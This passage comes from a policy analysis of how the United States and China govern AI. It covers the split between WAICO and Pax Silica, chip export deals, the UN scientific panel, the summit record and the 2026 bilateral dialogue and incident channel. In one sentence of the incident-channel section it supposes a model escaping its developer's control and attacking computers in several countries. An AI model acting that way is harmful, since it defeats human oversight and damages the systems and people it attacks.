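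Many governments nevertheless buy from both sides. Saudi Arabia has had a Huawei cloud region in Riyadh since 2023 and won approval for American chips in 2025. Kenya has a Huawei data centre and has joined WAICO, and in 2024 Microsoft and G42 announced $1 billion of investments there, including a geothermal-powered data centre. Keeping both suppliers gives these countries an alternative if one raises its prices or makes political demands.

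The two networks therefore exclude each other mainly in the data centres that hold the most advanced American chips, where Washington insists on it. G42 had to remove Huawei equipment from its data centres, but it could still build a model on Qwen. If rival blocs form, they will probably form first around hardware. Software would probably be harder to divide in the same way, because millions of people have already downloaded models such as Qwen.

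Washington could push for a wider separation. The State Department's draft letter warning Pax Silica members against competing initiatives could be read to cover WAICO. China has so far promised its partners that they do not have to choose sides.

Some states have also accepted rules from a third source, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU ratified it in May 2026. Georgia, Israel and Japan have signed it but not yet ratified it. Georgia signed the convention in 2024 and WAICO's agreement in 2026.

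### The state of common institutions

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who are to summarise the evidence on AI's risks and opportunities each year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments and other groups, planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can make binding rules or carry out inspections.

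The United States came to oppose even this. In September 2025 Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to exert central control over AI. In the General Assembly's February 2026 vote on the panel's members, 117 states were in favour and only the United States and Paraguay were against.

Governments have also held a series of AI summits since 2023, which have produced non-binding statements. The record of the two powers is less one-sided there:

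| Text or vote | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Two General Assembly resolutions on AI, 2024 | Led one and supported the other | Led one and supported the other |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Declined | Signed |
| Declaration on military AI, A Coruña, February 2026 | Declined | Declined |
| Members of the UN scientific panel, February 2026 | Voted against | Voted in favour |
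| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed |

The Trump administration can accept a general statement, as it did in New Delhi, but resists standing bodies that might acquire authority over AI. China supports UN bodies, which have so far required little of it. But it declined to endorse the A Coruña declaration, which dealt with its armed forces' use of AI and affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons.

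### Whether the chip deals caused the American withdrawal

The chip deals probably did not start the American withdrawal from common rules, because the withdrawal began before them. President Trump ordered the country out of the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the United States refused to sign the Paris AI summit statement in February. The first Gulf chip deal came in May. When Kratsios addressed the Security Council that September, BIS had reportedly not yet issued any licences under the Emirati deal.

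The administration's bilateral deals and its opposition to common institutions more likely share a cause. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends, in the same chapter, exporting American AI to allies and countering Chinese influence in international bodies. The plan also criticises the UN and other organisations for promoting burdensome regulation. An administration with these views would want bilateral deals and oppose common institutions, even if neither policy led to the other.

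The Biden administration also shows that a government can pursue bilateral chip deals while supporting joint international statements. It led one of the 2024 UN resolutions on AI during the same period that it reportedly licensed chips for Microsoft's site in the UAE.

The deals could still make the withdrawal last longer. A future president who wanted to rejoin common institutions would inherit partners that pay for access and a group of states that meets at Washington's invitation, and might see less need for those institutions. There is little sign yet that the deals have drawn partners away from the UN, and American allies in Europe and Asia voted for the scientific panel. But that vote did not require them to give anything up, and a proposal to put chip exports under common rules would test their independence much more.

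### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The Trump administration opposed global rules but opened talks on AI with China. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start the talks. Officials held the first round shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September. They met under the two countries' trade consultations, according to China Media Group's *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* (2026), rather than in a separate forum for AI safety.

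The two governments published similar accounts of what their leaders agreed at that summit. The White House fact sheet, which Berkowitz quotes, announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to SI", with the next meeting by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. China's list of eight points, in CCTV News' *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), includes the same dialogue, month and channel. The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese list calls it artificial intelligence throughout.

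Neither text defines an incident or specifies what one government must tell the other. If an American model escaped its developer's control and began attacking computers in several countries, Washington could warn Beijing through the channel but would not have to under the published terms, and Beijing would have no right to ask for the model's details. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups it set up.

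Beijing presents the talks as a supplement to wider institutions. In September a journalist asked Guo whether the new dialogue reflected the narrower American approach and could serve as a global framework. Guo answered that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, and that China was also willing to stay in contact with Washington, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). Diao Daming, a scholar at Renmin University, made a more ambitious claim, telling China Media Group that the dialogue would give global AI governance "dual-engine" leadership.

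Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. BIS had just announced its controls on rented compute, and Jensen Huang had abruptly resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. The official and press accounts of this meeting are less consistent with each other than those from September.

Bessent made the most specific claim, telling CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also described the agreement more narrowly, as a rule that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the decision to start a war.

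China's account confirms less. Its foreign ministry said that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, and that Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence". The ministry described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The reported military understanding therefore rests mainly on one American official's television interview. It is plausible, because the two governments agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But other states cannot tell what either government has promised until both publish the same text.

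Trump also told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. This does not contradict his talks with Xi, because he seems willing to accept limits that the United States negotiates with a rival of similar strength, but not limits that a group of weaker states could help to write. Both countries had declined to endorse the A Coruña declaration in February, yet by November they had reportedly reached an agreement with each other on part of the same subject.

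The talks have not made American chips especially attractive to Beijing. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they may buy under licence, because China wants to develop its own. If Congress banned Blackwell-class sales, it would also be harder to trade looser chip controls for safety commitments, as Mallaby has proposed.

### Three possible outcomes

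If each bloc set its own rules, Pax Silica members would adopt common standards for data centres and models, and WAICO members would adopt different ones, perhaps through Chinese contracts and training. A cloud company in Malaysia might need one certificate to buy Nvidia chips and another to join a Chinese-financed project. If the American standard banned Chinese equipment and the Chinese standard required it, the company could not hold both certificates.

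The lack of overlap between WAICO's members and the signatories of the San Francisco Declaration supports this prediction, and so does the draft State Department letter. But neither group has yet written technical rules that members must follow, and many states benefit from dealing with both sides and would not welcome having to choose. The prediction would become much stronger if Washington made chip deals conditional on leaving WAICO or giving up Chinese models. Giving up Chinese models would be especially hard for partners, because many have built their own systems on them.

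**Separate rules joined by a US–China understanding.** The United States and China would keep separate networks but agree on a few limits and apply them to their partners. The United States could write the limits into its chip deals. China could not control foreign users of models that Chinese companies had already published, so it would have to regulate those companies before release. An understanding about dangerous models would therefore probably require China to restrict open weights, which would make its offer to partners less attractive.

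Recent diplomacy supports this outcome more than the other two. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). They have set up a dialogue and an incident channel, and may have agreed on a principle for military AI. But the arrangement is fragile, because the trade truce around it runs only until 10 January 2027 and because it depends heavily on the two men's relationship. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

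Third states would have little say, because the United States and China could agree on limits in private and each present them to its partners as a condition of supply. The hub-and-spoke pattern would therefore survive, with two hubs. For Qatar, the main change would be that the terms of its supply from the United States also reflected Chinese interests.

Under **one common regime**, the United States, China and most other states would accept the same public rules and an inspectorate that none of them controlled. The General Assembly's vote for the scientific panel shows that most states want at least a common source of evidence, and both powers have endorsed broad principles at the summits. China regularly says it wants the UN to lead.

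Support for the UN does not imply support for binding limits, though. China's own organisation promises not to constrain its members much, and Beijing has not yet offered inspectors access to its largest training clusters. The American position is more openly hostile. A common regime would need both governments to change their policies, while the other two outcomes could follow from their current ones.

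An understanding between the United States and China could still lead to a common regime. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which other states then amended and joined. For AI, Washington and Beijing would first have to turn their private assurances into a published text, and then let other governments change it. The September agreement does not commit them to either step.
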